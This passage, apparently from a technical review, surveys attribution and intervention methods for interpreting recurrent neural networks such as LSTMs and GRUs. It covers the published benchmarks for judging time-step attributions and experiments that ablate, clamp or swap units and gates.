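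Barberan, Alemohammad and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroView-RNN*, changed the network so that its score is a sum over time by design. Instead of using only $h_T$, NeuroView-RNN passes every hidden state to the readout and gives each step its own weights:

$$s_y = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{t,y}^{\top}\max(h_t, 0).$$

Here $v_{t,y}$ holds the weights for class $y$ at step $t$, and the maximum replaces negative entries with zero. Each term is an exact contribution to the logit, with no need to decide how to divide a gate.

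However, the term for step $t$ measures the contribution of the hidden state at that step, not of the input. If the network receives a decisive value at step 5 and retains it until step 24, all 20 hidden states may contribute to the score because of that one input. Dividing each state among the inputs that shaped it raises the problem of the gates again.

The design also makes the readout much larger. For four classes, 128 hidden units and 2,844 time steps, the length of one of the datasets, it needs about 1.46 million weights, compared with 512 for a conventional readout. All sequences must have the same length, so shorter ones need padding. On 14 of 20 time-series datasets, the best NeuroView network was more accurate than every conventional network tested, including those that average their hidden states. On film reviews, the GRU version was slightly less accurate than a standard GRU,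 at 90.1% against 91.9% with the best word vectors.

The modified network's better accuracy on time series makes sense, because it no longer has to carry all its evidence to the last time step. For the same reason, it may learn to use its gates differently. The contributions of its time steps therefore explain only the modified network, and a standard GRU trained on the same data may rely on different steps.

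Barberan and colleagues mostly interpret the readout weights, which are the same for every sequence. This is reasonable when a time step has a fixed meaning, such as an hour of the day. But in a review, position 37 can hold any word, and the highest-weighted positions often held pronouns and prepositions. A time step's contribution to a prediction also depends on the hidden state $h_t$, so a large weight has no effect where $h_t$ is zero.

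Barberan and colleagues tested the weights on a two-class dataset with 24 time steps by setting the highest-weighted steps to zero. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 72.7% with one step zeroed and to 43.9% with five, then rose to 89.5% with ten. They attribute the recovery to zeroing steps with negative weights. The first drop shows that the network depended heavily on at least one highly weighted step, but the recovery shows that the effect of zeroing several steps together can't be inferred from ranking them individually.

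## Testing time-step attributions

Different ways of dividing the same class score can all add up correctly, so checking the sum doesn't show which one to trust. Researchers can check an attribution in four other ways. They can train a network on a task whose relevant inputs they know in advance and see whether the attribution identifies those inputs. With real text, they can join sentences from documents with different labels and see whether the highest-scoring word comes from a document with the predicted label. They can delete the highest-ranked inputs and measure how much the prediction changes. They can also give the network random weights and see whether the attribution changes.

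Tests that use a task with a known answer or a mixed document are valid only if the network uses the inputs the test's designers had in mind. Deletion tests measure the network's own response, but the altered sequence may be unlike any in the training data. Randomizing the weights can expose a method that ignores what the network learned, but a method can depend on the weights and still describe their effect wrongly.

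### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained one-unit LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a sequence. Each input vector has two entries. At two random steps, the first entry holds a number that counts toward the answer. At every other step, the second entry holds a number that the network must ignore. For subtraction, the answer is $n_a - n_b$, so the relevance should be $n_a$ at the earlier step, $-n_b$ at the later one and zero everywhere else. They trained 50 networks per task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, then tested the attributions on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps, where the networks' answers were still almost exact.

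| Method | Addition: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: relevance on the two numbers | Subtraction: correlation with the first number (ideal 1) | Subtraction: correlation with the second number (ideal −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.68% | 98.3% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
| Occlusion | 99.82% | 25.4% | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.92% | 49.4% | −0.26 | −0.50 |
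| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 99.95% | 99.3% | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Relevance propagation, half to the gate | 54.09% | 42.3% | 0.08 | −0.29 |

Unlike addition, subtraction depends on the order of the numbers, so the network must treat the second number differently from the first. An LSTM does this with its gates. Only two of the methods in the table still work on subtraction. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make the method's linear split of the gate inaccurate.

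Occlusion sets one input to zero and records how much the output falls, so it measures the effect on the output directly. But every training sequence contained two relevant numbers. Removing one gives the network an unfamiliar kind of input, and its output may be far from the number that remains. The low score therefore shows that these networks compute $n_a - n_b$ only on the kind of sequence they trained on, so the "known answer" describes the task better than it describes the network.

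Arras and colleagues rightly treat the task as a necessary test, not a sufficient one, given the signal-only rule's trouble with larger LSTMs.

### Mixed documents and verb agreement

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tests attributions on hybrid documents, made by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining them ten at a time. A trained network classified each hybrid document, and an attribution scored a hit if its highest-scoring word for the predicted class came from an original document with that label. The datasets included newsgroup posts on 20 topics and Yelp reviews. The newsgroup results are easier to interpret, because a word chosen at random already scored a hit about 70% of the time on Yelp.

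They also tested attributions on verb agreement, using unaltered sentences from Wikipedia. The network reads everything before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is correct, the highest-scoring word should be the subject, which may be many words back.

| Method | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Verb agreement, GRU | Verb agreement, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
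| Size of the gradient | 45% | 25% | 48% | 63% |
| Gradient times input | 79% | 59% | 81% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% | 60% | 90% | 78% |
| Occlusion of one word | 78% | 60% | 91% | 86% |
| Cell-state scores | 75% | 77% | 84% | 86% |
| Relevance propagation | 82% | 79% | 90% | 86% |
| LIMSSE | 85% | 83% | 62% | 67% |
| Random word | 20% | 22% | 27% | 27% |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 66% | 66% |

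LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced in the same paper, fits a linear model to the network's scores on random stretches of up to six words. It is the best method on newsgroups, where a single word often reveals the topic. On verb agreement it does no better than always choosing the last word, because a six-word stretch often leaves out either the subject or the words that separate it from the verb. Relevance propagation, when it assigns no relevance to the gates, comes close to the best result in all four columns. DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a neutral input, scores within a point of relevance propagation.

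The gradient methods do better on the newsgroup GRU than on the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues suggest that this is because GRU states stay between −1 and 1, where the tanh is closer to a straight line.

The right answers in these tests are approximate. A positive review can contain a neutral sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural although it isn't a noun. Human judgment would be no more reliable as a standard. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network could well learn it as a sign of that topic. One attribution method highlighted the name, but a human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

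### Gradients that fade for early steps

On the newsgroup LSTM, the size of the gradient did little better than picking a word at random. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that such scores, often called saliency, fade for early inputs in the same way as the learning signal. They drop the terms that contain recurrent weight matrices, which vanish over long distances if the largest eigenvalue is below 1, and approximate the effect of one state on the next by

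$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t .$$

This overstates the loss. Along the direct path through the cell state, the output gate and the slope of the tanh apply only once, at the last step, and only the forget gates multiply at every step:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial c_t} \approx o_T \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(c_T)\big) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k .$$

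Fading attribution scores for early inputs are still a problem for cells with short memory spans, but fading can also be faithful to the model. If the forget gates erased an early input, that input should have a low score.

To separate these cases, Ismail and colleagues made sequences of random noise, 100 steps long with 100 features per step, and added a block of ones for one class or subtracted it for the other. When the block lay in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was only 53.4% accurate. It had hardly learned to use those steps, so an empty map there is not a failure of the gradient. A block between steps 30 and 70 is a better test, because the LSTM classified 98.6% of these sequences correctly. Yet the overlap between its gradient map and the input was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for a block at the end, the overlap was only 0.019. The measure compares magnitudes as well as positions,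 so a faint map in the right place could also score close to zero.

To fix this, they added input-cell attention to the LSTM, so that each step receives a learned weighted mixture of all the inputs so far. This gives the gradient a short route from the last step to the first. The overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three positions, and accuracy was 100%. As with NeuroView-RNN, the resulting maps explain the modified network, not the original.

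Brain scans provided a better check on the ordinary LSTM. The networks had to identify which task a person had performed in the scanner, and each sequence ended with a rest period that gave no information about the task. Of the 10% of inputs ranked highest by the LSTM's gradient, more than 70% came from the rest period. Removing these inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs ranked highest for the attention network lowered it by 6%. The LSTM evidently relied on earlier inputs that its gradient had ranked too low.

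The gradient may still have measured the score's sensitivity correctly. A small change in the scan during the rest period may move the score more than a small change earlier, even though the evidence for the class came from the task.

### Deleting the highest-ranked words

In their second experiment, Arras and colleagues removed words from 1,849 sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A bidirectional LSTM had sorted the sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with an accuracy of 46.3% on the full test set. From each correctly classified sentence they removed up to three words, starting with the most relevant to the true class, which should lower accuracy. From each misclassified sentence they removed the words with the lowest relevance, which should raise it. They scaled the results so that 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing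 words in the order given by occlusion scores based on class probabilities.

| Method | Correct sentences, most relevant words removed | Misclassified sentences, least relevant words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| Relevance propagation, half to the gate | −3 | 3 |
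| Occlusion, change in the logit | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, change in the probability | 100 | 100 |

Occlusion is the benchmark here because it ranks words by nearly the same operation that the test performs. Its score is therefore a useful ceiling, but not evidence that occlusion explains the network best. The methods also rank differently here than in the arithmetic results. Contextual decomposition failed the subtraction test but does well here, while gradient times input passed subtraction but falls well behind here. Signal-only relevance propagation is the only method that did well on both, at least when the words removed were evidence for the class.

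### The objection to deletion

Deleting words from a sentence often makes it ungrammatical, and setting a stretch of a heartbeat trace to zero creates a signal that no heart produces. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unnatural input. Poerner and colleagues avoided deletion in their own tests partly for this reason.

Recurrence makes the problem worse because every gate after the deleted step depends on the hidden state. Deleting "not" from "the acting is not good" changes the hidden state the network has when it reads "good", so it computes different gates and a different candidate for that word. Some of this difference is the effect of "not", which an attribution should include, but some may come from gate values that never arise in a complete sentence. The change in the network's score combines the two. When three words are deleted at once, the attribution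 scores for the second and third were also computed with the first still in place.

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), described in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), deletes the highest-ranked inputs, trains new networks on the altered data and measures their accuracy. Because the new networks are trained on data with deletions, they are not tested on an unfamiliar kind of input. But they are different networks from the one being explained, and if they are recurrent, they may have learned different gates. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the general point that ROAR mostly measures which inputs matter in the dataset, whereas ordinary deletion tests the particular model.

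Redundant inputs cause a further difficulty, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. If a review calls a film dreadful twice, accuracy may not fall until both mentions are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the procedure is also persistently biased toward blurry attributions.

The other reply is to replace inputs with realistic values. *GRAIL* (2026) scores each attribution method on time-series classifiers twice, once with a neutral replacement and once with regenerated values that resemble the data, because the result depends on the replacement. Its classifiers are all convolutional networks. In a GRU or an LSTM, realistic values would make unusual gate settings less likely, but gates at later time steps would still respond to the replaced values.

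### The right time step and the wrong feature

With synthetic data, the replacement can come from the same distribution as the original noise. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) does this with 70 datasets, most with 50 features measured over 50 steps. A constant added to some entries, or subtracted from them, marks the class. The paper compares gradient, occlusion and Shapley-based methods on LSTMs, convolutional networks and Transformers, and reports results for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

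Most methods found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every feature at those steps, informative or not. A clinician might correctly learn that the third hour mattered but be misled about whether heart rate or blood pressure was the reason. For the LSTM, masking the inputs that an attribution ranked highest lowered accuracy about as fast as masking inputs in random order.

The deletion results also disagreed with the known answers. In most cases, the methods that produced the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision (the share of highlighted inputs that are informative) and the lowest recall (the share of informative inputs that they highlight). The usual explanation for such a conflict did not apply because the deleted inputs had been replaced realistically. One remaining explanation is that a network may not need every informative input, so the inputs it uses can differ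 from the designer's list even when both the attribution and the test are sound.

To separate time from feature, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which works on top of any attribution method $R$. It first masks all features at step $t$ and adds up the changes across the whole map:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum_{i,k} \big| R_{i,k}(X) - R_{i,k}(X^{\setminus t}) \big| ,$$

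where $X^{\setminus t}$ is the sequence with step $t$ masked. For steps above a threshold, it then masks one feature at a time and computes $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$ in the same way. The final score is the product $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}} \times \Delta_t^{\text{time}}$.

With plain gradients on a convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved between sequences. Both starting scores were poor, and rescaling takes a lot of computation. If every step passes the threshold, a sequence with 50 features and 50 steps needs 2,550 extra attribution maps. Because rescaling measures changes in the attribution map rather than in the prediction, it can also have the same faults as the underlying attribution method.

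### Randomizing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test that replaces the trained weights with random ones and compares the new attribution with the old. The weights can be randomized all at once, layer by layer from one end of the network, or in a single layer. The test doesn't require a known answer or an altered input. For a linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so it changes with the weights. An attribution that stays the same after the weights are randomized doesn't depend on what the network learned.

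The test's outcome depends on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, using tasks that determined which object mattered. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, both passed, so the test did not favor either.

Both papers concern image networks, and an LSTM would need some care. Random weights and zero biases put its forget gates near 0.5, so content from ten steps back keeps about 0.1% of its size, and most attributions would concentrate on the last few steps. If a trained LSTM's map looks much the same, the pattern may reflect the architecture more than anything the network learned about the class.

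### Do the earlier rankings hold?

In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues left out integrated gradients because the method had done worse than contextual decomposition and relevance propagation in earlier work. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, reached a more favorable verdict, mainly using GRUs. They argue that the usual deletion test treats integrated gradients unfairly. If the two most important inputs push the prediction in opposite directions, removing both may leave it unchanged. Jang and colleagues therefore remove inputs one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and add up every change in the class probabilities $F$:

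$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $x_k$ is the sequence after $k$ removals. They call this the cumulative prediction difference. On hospital records, with death as the outcome to predict, it changed the ranking:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 removals (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
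| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated gradients, ranked with sign | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ are newer methods for time series. TIMING is Jang and colleagues' own version of integrated gradients, which keeps random segments of the sequence at their real values along the path. It ranks first on their measure, CPD, but fourth on the older one. CPD relies on deletion, so the objection to altered inputs applies to it too. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could inflate its CPD by alternating between inputs that support the class and inputs that oppose it.

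This comparison includes neither relevance propagation nor contextual decomposition, so it doesn't overturn their earlier lead. It also fits the 2018 results better than it first appears to, because in Poerner and colleagues' tests, integrated gradients nearly matched relevance propagation on GRUs but fell behind on LSTMs. The method's poor reputation may therefore come mostly from its results on LSTMs.

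Newer work gives more reason to doubt any single ranking. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) placed a short pattern in noise and scored three attribution methods by deletion and by how well they located the pattern. The two scores correlated only weakly and often differed on which class had the better attributions. Their networks were convolutional, but Ismail and colleagues had found a similar conflict in a benchmark that included LSTMs.

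Differences in method also make results hard to combine. *TimeSliver* (2026) retrains on the highest-ranked time points and averages the accuracy of four architectures, which makes the score an even less direct test of the network that produced the attribution. Baer (2026) offers *xaitimesynth*, a shared software package for synthetic tests, because each study currently builds its own tests.

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) includes an LSTM, but it predicts how long an engine will last instead of assigning a class. Besides deletion, the paper's design includes two other checks. One adds slight noise to the input to see whether the attribution ranking stays the same, and the other compares the attribution maps of two LSTMs that differ in their random starting point. Both checks would be useful for classifiers too, since an attribution that changes between equally good networks may be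 faithful to each but is weak evidence about the task.

For LSTMs that classify text, signal-only relevance propagation has the best record across the published tests, except on inputs that act only through a gate. For GRUs, integrated gradients are a reasonable alternative. For time series with many features, no method has a comparable record on recurrent networks.

### From inputs to mechanism

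A method that passes these tests supports a claim about which inputs mattered, and sometimes about whether they counted for or against the class. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a flat list of scores can't faithfully explain a time-series model's general behavior, and proposes judging explanations by a directed graph of influences. A flat list can't show that one time step acts by changing the effect of another.

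In the subtraction task, even a perfect attribution can leave open how the network computes the answer. One LSTM might reverse the sign of the second number when writing it to the cell. Another might store the two numbers in separate cells and subtract them in the readout. The correct relevance is $n_a$ and $-n_b$ for both networks, but closing the same gate in each could have quite different effects.

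## Intervening on units and gates

A network's state usually holds more information than its answer depends on. For example, it might be possible to tell from an LSTM's final state how many words a review contained, even if length makes no difference to the review's class. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore distinguish between information that researchers can decode from a network and information that its later computations use. Testing whether a network uses a piece of information requires changing that information in the state and running the rest of the computation.

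### Decoding a running calculation

The diagnostic classifiers of Hupkes and colleagues show how much decoding alone can reveal. Their GRU, the best of 20 they trained on nested sums, could have been using either of two left-to-right strategies. The recursive strategy computes each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results from outside it. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total for the whole expression and stores only the plus and minus signs it will need later. After the "three" in "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the inner bracket, while the cumulative strategy holds 6, the value of 5 − (2 − 3).

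For each strategy, Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear model to predict these intermediate values from the hidden state at every step. On expressions with nine numbers, longer than any in the GRU's training data, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another classifier recovered whether the running calculation was in addition or subtraction mode with 93% accuracy. However, the decoded total changed a little at every step, even though the true total often stays the same for several steps. The classifiers also did badly on expressions that nest to the right, although the cumulative strategy needs no stored signs for these.

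The gates were harder to interpret. Several reset gates were near 0 much of the time, so those units computed their candidates almost entirely from the current input. A gate affects the state only through multiplication, and Hupkes and colleagues point out that a linear classifier could miss what it encodes. But a more flexible classifier might construct a feature that the network never uses.

Researchers now usually call such classifiers probes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the peak of this work to 2016–2019. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) illustrates the difference between information that can be decoded from a network's state and information the network uses. It examines an LSTM that reads Basque sentences in both directions and predicts the missing suffixes of words. Even when the LSTM predicted the wrong suffix, its state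 largely encoded the information needed for the right one.

### Correcting a state in mid-sentence

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used diagnostic classifiers to change a network's state. They tested an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units on whether it gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. In "the boy near the cars greets", the plural "cars" comes between the singular subject and its verb and can cause an error. Classifiers that predicted singular or plural from the second layer's cell state were 91% accurate on sentences the model got right and 65% accurate on sentences it got wrong. In the sentences it got wrong, the state often encoded the subject's number poorly at the subject itself, before any intervening noun appeared.

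Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened just after the subject. If $E$ is the classifier's error relative to the correct number, they changed the hidden state by

$$h \leftarrow h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5,$$

and did the same for the cell state. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsensical sentences with the same grammar.

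The gain shows that the direction found by the classifier affects a verb several words later. It doesn't mean that the model became better at grammar, because the intervention uses the correct answer. Classifiers could also read grammatical number from the gates more accurately at later steps, although Giulianelli and colleagues never altered the gates directly. This is expected, since every gate depends on the previous hidden state.

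### Ablation, clamping and swapping

Ablation usually sets a unit to zero or to its average value. Clamping holds a gate at a chosen value. Swapping copies a value from a run on one input into a run on another, so the replacement is at least a value the network produces.

The effect of an intervention on an LSTM depends on which vector it changes, so the vector has to be specified. Setting a unit's $h_t$ to zero at one step hides its content from the readout and other units. The content stays in the cell state and can reappear in $h_{t+1}$, whereas setting $c_t$ to zero erases it.

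In the three-step cell, the last forget gate is 0.5 and the final cell state is −0.17, so the review counts as negative. Clamping that gate at 0.9 gives

$$c_3 = 0.9 \times 0.62 + 0.8 \times (-0.6) = 0.558 - 0.48 = 0.078,$$

and the class becomes positive. The cell still writes the same content at every step. Any forget gate above about 0.77 reverses the class, because that is where the retained praise outweighs the new criticism. The unrolled sum gives step 3 a share of −0.48 both before and after the change. It records the reversal as a larger share for step 1, which rises from 0.36 to 0.65, although the only thing that changed was a gate at step 3.

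Swapping gates and candidates separately can show whether two inputs differ in control or in content. Suppose a second review has the same first two parts but ends with a mild complaint. Both reviews reach step 3 with a cell state of 0.62. At that step, the first review has a forget gate of 0.5, an input gate of 0.8 and a candidate of −0.6. The second has values of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5.

| Gates from | Candidate from | Final cell state | Class |
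|---|---|---|---|
| First review | First review | −0.17 | Negative |
| Second review | First review | 0.44 | Positive |
| First review | Second review | −0.09 | Negative |
| Second review | Second review | 0.46 | Positive |

Exchanging the gates reverses the class of both reviews, while exchanging the candidates reverses neither, so the two reviews get different labels because of their gates. If the second review had instead ended with praise, and had the same gates as the first and a candidate of 0.3, exchanging the candidates would have changed −0.17 to 0.55, and exchanging the gates would have had no effect.

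In a longer sequence, the swapped gates would change $h_3$ and, through it, every later gate. We can measure the direct effect of the swap by holding the later gates at their original values, or the total effect by letting them change. The total effect may have the opposite sign from the direct effect.

### Removing a gate before or after training

Clamping a gate in a trained network shows whether that network depends on the gate. To find out whether the task requires the gate, we have to train a new network without it. If we clamp the three-step cell's forget gate at 1 and change nothing else, the cell ends at $0.8 - 0.1 - 0.48 = 0.22$ and gets the review wrong, so the trained cell depends on its forget gate. But the task does not require one, because a cell trained without a forget gate could learn to write −0.8 at step 3 instead of −0.48. It would then end at −0.1 and get the review right.

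Neuroscientists have seen a similar difference in songbirds. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, while permanent damage to the region caused only a temporary loss. The silencing also disturbed the circuits that depended on the region.

Levy and colleagues trained language models without gates or with a simpler candidate. Their results are strong evidence that gates matter more than the recurrent candidate for what an LSTM can learn in language modeling, but they don't show which decisions of a particular trained LSTM depend on its gates.

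### A unit that follows sentiment

The best-known single unit in a gated network comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, without sentiment labels, to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a simple sentiment classifier to the network's final cell states on film reviews. It was 92.88% accurate with all 4,096 units, and a threshold on one unit alone reached 92.30%.

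Radford and colleagues also clamped the unit while the network generated reviews. A value of 1 produced positive reviews and a value of −1 produced negative ones, although some of the negative reviews still contained favorable sentences. So the unit influenced the generated text as well as tracking sentiment.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) questioned the importance of the sentiment unit. Removing it only marginally affected how well the classifier detected sentiment, and could improve it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment unit.

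Both sets of results can be true, because one unit may be enough to classify a review even if many other units carry the same information. In that case, removing the unit lowers accuracy only slightly. How much we learn about the LSTM from removing a unit also depends on where we remove it. If we leave it out of only the classifier's inputs, it has still taken part in every recurrent update, so its influence may remain in the other units.

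Donnelly and Roegiest also used adversarial examples to show that the final cell state is particularly sensitive to the end of the text. Radford and colleagues had thought the network might be concentrating on the last few sentences when their accuracy on longer Yelp reviews stopped improving with more labelled data. A unit that follows sentiment well can therefore still give a poor summary of a whole review.

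Later work on large language models has moved from single units to directions that combine many units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction captures most of the sentiment information across a range of models, and that intervening along that direction changes the models' behavior on tasks including the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

### Two units that carry grammatical number

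Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that carry a subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) forward to its verb. They used the same language model as Giulianelli and colleagues and set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. The two units that stood out were 776, whose removal mainly affected sentences with plural subjects, and 988, whose removal mainly affected those with singular subjects.

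| Sentence | Intact network | Plural unit (776) removed | Singular unit (988) removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | Little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |

"Little change" means a drop of less than 10 points. Accuracy falls most when a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb. In a varied set of natural sentences, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit made little difference. Lakretz and colleagues would probably have missed the singular unit without the controlled sentences.

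The gates of both units behave as expected of a memory. At a subject of the matching number, the forget gate clears the old content and the input gate opens. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, protecting the stored number from the nouns in between. The output gate opens just before the verb. The one exception to this pattern is that the input gate does not close completely at the word right after the subject, perhaps because that word could be the second half of a compound noun.

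These gates need a signal that the subject's phrase is over. Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the depth of each word in the sentence's grammatical structure, and found that it gave unusually large weights to a small set of units. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even across another clause with its own verb, and its activity then drops sharply. Its connections to the forget gates of the two number units are strongly positive (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean of the incoming weights), and its connections to their input gates are strongly negative (16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below). While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their content and block new input.

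This is one of the most complete accounts of gating in a trained LSTM, but some parts are better supported than others. The single-unit ablations directly support the role of the number units. The evidence for unit 1150 comes from its activity, its weights and an ablation of all the syntax units together, which reduced accuracy on most of the harder sentences. A more direct test would remove unit 1150 while clamping the number units' gates at their usual values. If accuracy then recovered, the unit would matter mainly because it controls those gates.

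### Selective units and compensation

The number units are selective, meaning that they respond mainly to one recognizable property, and they also matter a great deal. Hu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and colleagues, which found that a unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to its importance for a task, but also cite image networks in which changing interpretable units did affect behavior. Selectivity is therefore a reason to test a unit, though the test may show that the unit matters little.

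An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret. Removing either number unit made little difference to "the boys greet", although the network still needed the noun's number to predict the verb. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units in the second layer that store the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units. Each may have seemed unimportant on its own because the others stored the same information.

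The long-range units almost always held the correct grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units, which track the number of the latest noun, may have outweighed them. If so, the network can give a wrong answer at the readout even when its memory and gates are correct.

The rest of a network may also react to an ablation. In Transformers, later components can partly compensate for a removed attention head, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies with the input. In an LSTM, a missing value in $h_t$ changes every gate at step $t+1$, so the measured effect combines what the unit did with how the gates responded to its absence. To identify a unit's role, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where and when an effect should appear, and which quantities should stay the same.

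### States that no input would produce

Swapping uses real values, but it can combine them into a state the network would not naturally produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states of a two-unit network fill a circle of radius 1, they include $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Taking the first value from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ from its center. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside almost any region of natural states, except a box whose sides are parallel to the unit axes. They also measured shifts away from natural states in language models for three common intervention methods.

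An unnatural state is harmless if the computation that follows ignores the difference. For a function $\psi$ and a set of states $X$, a change $v$ is harmless in this sense when

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Intervening on a unit or gate is harmful when it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. The network may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't ordinarily use, which makes a wrong hypothesis look right. Or the intervention may alter behavior only in a context that the experiment didn't include.

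In a recurrent network, $\psi$ should cover all the remaining steps. Changing an LSTM cell whose output gate is closed has no effect on the current hidden state, so someone who stopped the experiment there would conclude that the change is harmless. But the output gate may open ten steps later, and the changed value may then decide the class. Grant, Han and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a training term that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones. They describe this as a first step, and this closeness does not guarantee that the conclusion is right.

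### Swapping a number between two sequences

A network may represent a quantity along a direction that combines many units. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for this in GRUs and LSTMs that had learned to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then a signal, produce the same number of response tokens, and stop. A network could do this by counting up before the signal and down after it, or by keeping two separate counts and stopping when they are equal.

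Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation $Q$ of the hidden state that gathers the hypothesized variable into a few coordinates. A matrix $D$ selects those coordinates, and the swap replaces them in a target state with their values from a source state:

$$h^{\text{new}} = Q^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q h^{\text{target}} + D\,Q h^{\text{source}}\big].$$

For an LSTM, $h$ is the hidden and cell states concatenated. If the target state has three responses left to produce and the source has seven, replacing the target's count with the source's should make the network produce seven more responses.

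When several kinds of token could appear before the signal, the program with a single count fitted both GRUs and LSTMs better than the program with two counts. The rotation matters because swapping individual units can fail even when they appear to track the count. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units appeared to track the count closely, but swapping their values produced the right behavior in only 39.9% of trials, with no consistent pattern in the errors. In an LSTM of the same size, swapping the count along a single direction, learned with a more flexible linear map than a rotation, worked in 82.6% of trials.

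The stored numbers were not fully discrete. In a GRU with 128 units, swaps became gradually less reliable for larger counts and for counts further apart. A program that stored whole numbers exactly should not fail in this way.

When the same token appeared before and after the signal, rotations worked poorly for GRUs. The more flexible linear map raised accuracy above 95%, but for both programs. The single count equals the difference between the two separate counts, so a map that doesn't have to keep variables at right angles can construct one description from the other. A successful swap therefore shows that one can control the network through a variable, but it doesn't always show that the network's own algorithm uses that variable.

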